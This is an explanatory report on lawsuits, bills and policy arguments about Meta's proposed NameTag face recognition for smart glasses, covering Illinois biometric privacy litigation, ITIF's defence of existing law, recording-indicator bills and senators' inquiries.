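On 4 September 2026, two fathers and their children sued Meta in federal court in Chicago. Francisco Alvarez and his son live in Illinois, and Jeremy Wahl and his daughter live in California. They allege that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag and two image-generating AI models, Emu and Muse Image. According to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), Meta extracted faceprints from those photos and stored them without a published retention policy, written notice or consent, all of which Illinois law requires. The complaint covers images of non-users as well as users, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

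The plaintiffs also make claims under California law, including its constitutional right to privacy and a statute against using someone's likeness commercially without permission. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose image has appeared on Facebook or Instagram since September 2021, or in prompts to Meta's image models, and separate classes for Illinois and California. Under the Illinois act they seek the usual $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

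The plaintiffs claim that Meta injured them by computing and keeping their faceprints to build NameTag. They can't claim that anyone's glasses recognised them, because Meta never switched the feature on. If Meta did collect the faceprints, it doesn't matter under the Illinois act that the feature never reached customers. Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In Bryant v. Compass Group (2020), the appeals court that covers Illinois held that losing the chance to give or refuse informed consent to biometric collection meets that requirement.

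Showing that it happened is harder. WIRED and Buchodi found no faceprints supplied by Meta, and they could not tell from the code whose photos had trained the software. The plaintiffs also describe how NameTag could compare faces with biometric data that Meta had stored from its platforms. That is plausible, but the code is not evidence that Meta had created a gallery of such data. Meta told WIRED that the suit was "without merit" and misrepresented its work.

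In November 2026 Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action about facial data and AI training, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. This is very probably the same case, and the motion is the latest reported step. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photos. They will have trouble showing this without Meta's records, which they would normally get only if the case went ahead. A judge could reasonably let the case proceed for that reason, or dismiss the claims as guesswork.

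Meta's other argument could matter far more to bystanders. The Illinois act, as quoted in a court filing in *Daniel Fee v Illinois Institute of Technology*, exempts any "financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution" that is subject to a federal financial privacy law. Meta says that it qualifies because it has a financial services subsidiary. Universities have argued that they qualify because they administer student loans. In the Patterson case, the court refused to dismiss the claims against Lewis University on this basis. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney describes an earlier case in which a court would not accept, so early in the proceedings, that the company behind an employer's fingerprint system was a financial institution.

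Neither ruling settles the question for Meta, which argues that its payments subsidiary makes it an exempt "affiliate". If that argument succeeds, the Illinois act will not apply to Meta "in any manner". The company could then release NameTag in Chicago without asking anyone there for consent to collect a faceprint, and other technology companies would have a strong incentive to own a payments business.

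### The case for relying on existing law

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that also criticised reporting of the 2019 bias study, published the fullest reply to calls for new restrictions. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues that demands for rules aimed at such devices are premature because policymakers can already deal with most of the problems.

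Ambrose sees the reaction to smart glasses as a repeat of the "tech panic cycle" that followed cameras and, later, camera phones. A malicious person could already livestream from a phone all day without any warning light. Police body cameras met resistance in the 2010s, but the public has since largely accepted them. Smart glasses also translate conversations and help blind people identify objects and avoid hazards, and restrictions could put those benefits at risk.

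Ambrose also cites laws that already apply. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many of them dating from the 1960s. Federal health privacy rules could serve as a framework for hospitals. New York's courts exclude smart glasses, but they also forbid filming or taking photos with a phone. In each case the law targets the conduct rather than the device, so it would still apply if someone put the same camera in a pendant.

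Ambrose accepts that some people misuse the glasses and that black-market accessories can block the recording light without triggering Meta's tamper detection. Ambrose proposes copying laws against radar jammers and covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. Companies may also improve their own safeguards, and Apple has applied for a patent on a sound or vibration that would signal recording. For the longer term, ITIF wants a comprehensive federal privacy law that would cover every technology.

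This is a good answer to people who want to ban smart glasses, but a weaker one to the coalition, which wants Meta to leave face recognition out of them. Ambrose's examples are about recording, and a law on recording conversations does not stop a man from silently learning a woman's name. The comparison with phones doesn't quite fit either, because an ordinary phone camera doesn't name the people in front of it.

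The principle behind the argument is still worth applying to face recognition. On this view, the law should punish stalkers, whether they use Meta's glasses, PimEyes or a private investigator, and leave blind people free to use the feature to find their friends. Banning it burdens every honest wearer in order to stop a few dishonest ones, who have other tools.

The coalition's best response is that punishment works poorly when victims don't know what happened. A covert video often ends up online, where the woman in it may find it and take it to the police, but a match on a stranger's phone leaves her with nothing to report. If victims traced one malicious identification in a thousand, a $10,000 fine would cost offenders an average of $10 per identification. Even victims who find out may get little help from the police, as Mina's case showed. Penalties also can't undo some harms, such as the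 exposure of a shelter's secret address.

Ambrose's own analogy also helps the coalition, because the law on jammers is a rule about a particular technology. It bans selling jammers as well as using them, since lawmakers decided that it was better to keep them off the market than to wait for each driver to misuse one. But a jammer has almost no legitimate use for an ordinary buyer, whereas NameTag has at least one very good use. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the kind of law than about how much good the feature would do, and for how many people. The jammer seems the better comparison for glasses that name strangers, but it is a poor one for glasses that name only the people on a blind woman's list of friends.

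The federal privacy law that ITIF favours does not exist yet. Depending on its details, it could give bystanders across the country a right like Illinois's, or replace the Illinois act with something weaker.

### Rules on recording

Legislators have recently focused mostly on recording. California's legislature passed a bill to penalise people who used smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). Even if signed, the bill would have done little about NameTag, whose main dangers arise in public places, such as on pavements and trains and outside clinics.

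Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would go further and forbid companies to make or sell wearable recording devices in the state without a light or other visible indicator. It would also ban accessories that defeat the indicator, much as Ambrose suggests. Wearers would need specific permission to record anyone, with narrow exceptions such as police investigations, and retailers would have to give buyers a separate document explaining the rules. As of 5 June 2026, the bill was still awaiting a committee report, according to *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026).

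The Pennsylvania bill might unintentionally affect NameTag because it defines the indicator as one showing that a device is "capturing sound or video". If a court decided that the frames NameTag analyses count as video, the light would have to be on during recognition, and the wearer might need permission from everyone in view. If the software used single still images and saved none of them, Meta could argue that the bill did not apply. A bill meant to restrict face recognition would be clearer if it mentioned it explicitly.

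Dozens of consumers are suing Meta, alleging that it secretly stores private videos from the glasses and trains AI models on them. In September they added claims for bystanders who never agreed to appear in the videos (Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg think the new claims raise the question of whether privacy laws adequately protect people who don't use the product (Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*). A ruling for the bystanders would help people whom the glasses film. For it to also help people whom NameTag identifies, the court's reasoning would have to cover images that Meta never keeps.

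Ambrose writes that an advocacy group in Germany filed a criminal complaint over Meta's glasses in August, and that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, is reportedly drafting rules. A British petition asks Parliament to ban the sale of smart glasses. Kimery (2026), in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, reports that regulators are moving from warnings to restrictions on wearable cameras. A complete ban on the glasses would also block NameTag, but it would go much further than the coalition asks and take away the descriptions that blind wearers already use.

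### Rules on recognition

A bill revived in September would require Congress to explicitly authorise any use of biometric systems by federal agencies, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026). The bill addresses government use, so it could restrict tools such as Mobile Fortify but would not stop Meta from selling NameTag to the public. It might matter more to immigrants and protesters than anything Meta decides, because agents already have the government's software.

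The three senators who wrote to Meta in March asked about face recognition. Besides consent, they asked whether Meta would match faces to Facebook and Instagram profiles or share results with the Department of Homeland Security. They also feared that the glasses might reveal information about people with private profiles, a possibility that goes beyond the versions described in the Times report. They gave the company until 6 April to reply.

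By October the focus had shifted to covert filming, which makes sense politically because covert filming has identifiable victims and NameTag so far has none. Wyden and Markey sent Meta a second letter, which *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) describes as the start of an inquiry. The letter deals mostly with covert filming, intimate images and AI training. The senators ask whether Meta carried out human rights checks before it launched the glasses, and whether it specifically considered voyeurism. One question is whether people can have their biometric data deleted if the glasses have captured it, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026). *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that Meta had until 25 November to answer. Individual senators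 cannot force a company to reply, so the letters work mainly by drawing attention to the questions.

### Has anyone drawn the red line?

No US state is known to have banned face recognition in consumer glasses outright, and neither has the EU. Illinois law and the GDPR come closest in practice, because both require consent and nobody can get consent from a crowd. The coalition's proposal is stricter and would forbid Meta to offer the feature even if everyone in view had agreed, at a private dinner as well as on a train.

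Since January 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private entities from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops and restaurants. The ordinance seems broad enough to cover a customer using NameTag in a café, but probably not someone using it on the pavement outside. It shows that a legislature can ban private face recognition without banning cameras, though a café owner would struggle to tell which customers were breaking the rule.

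In response to these laws, Amazon left face recognition out of its Ring doorbells in Illinois, Texas and Portland when it introduced the feature elsewhere in late 2025. Meta could do the same with NameTag, using the location of the wearer's phone. That would protect a survivor in Chicago from the glasses only while she stayed in Illinois, and she might have to leave the state to escape the man looking for her.
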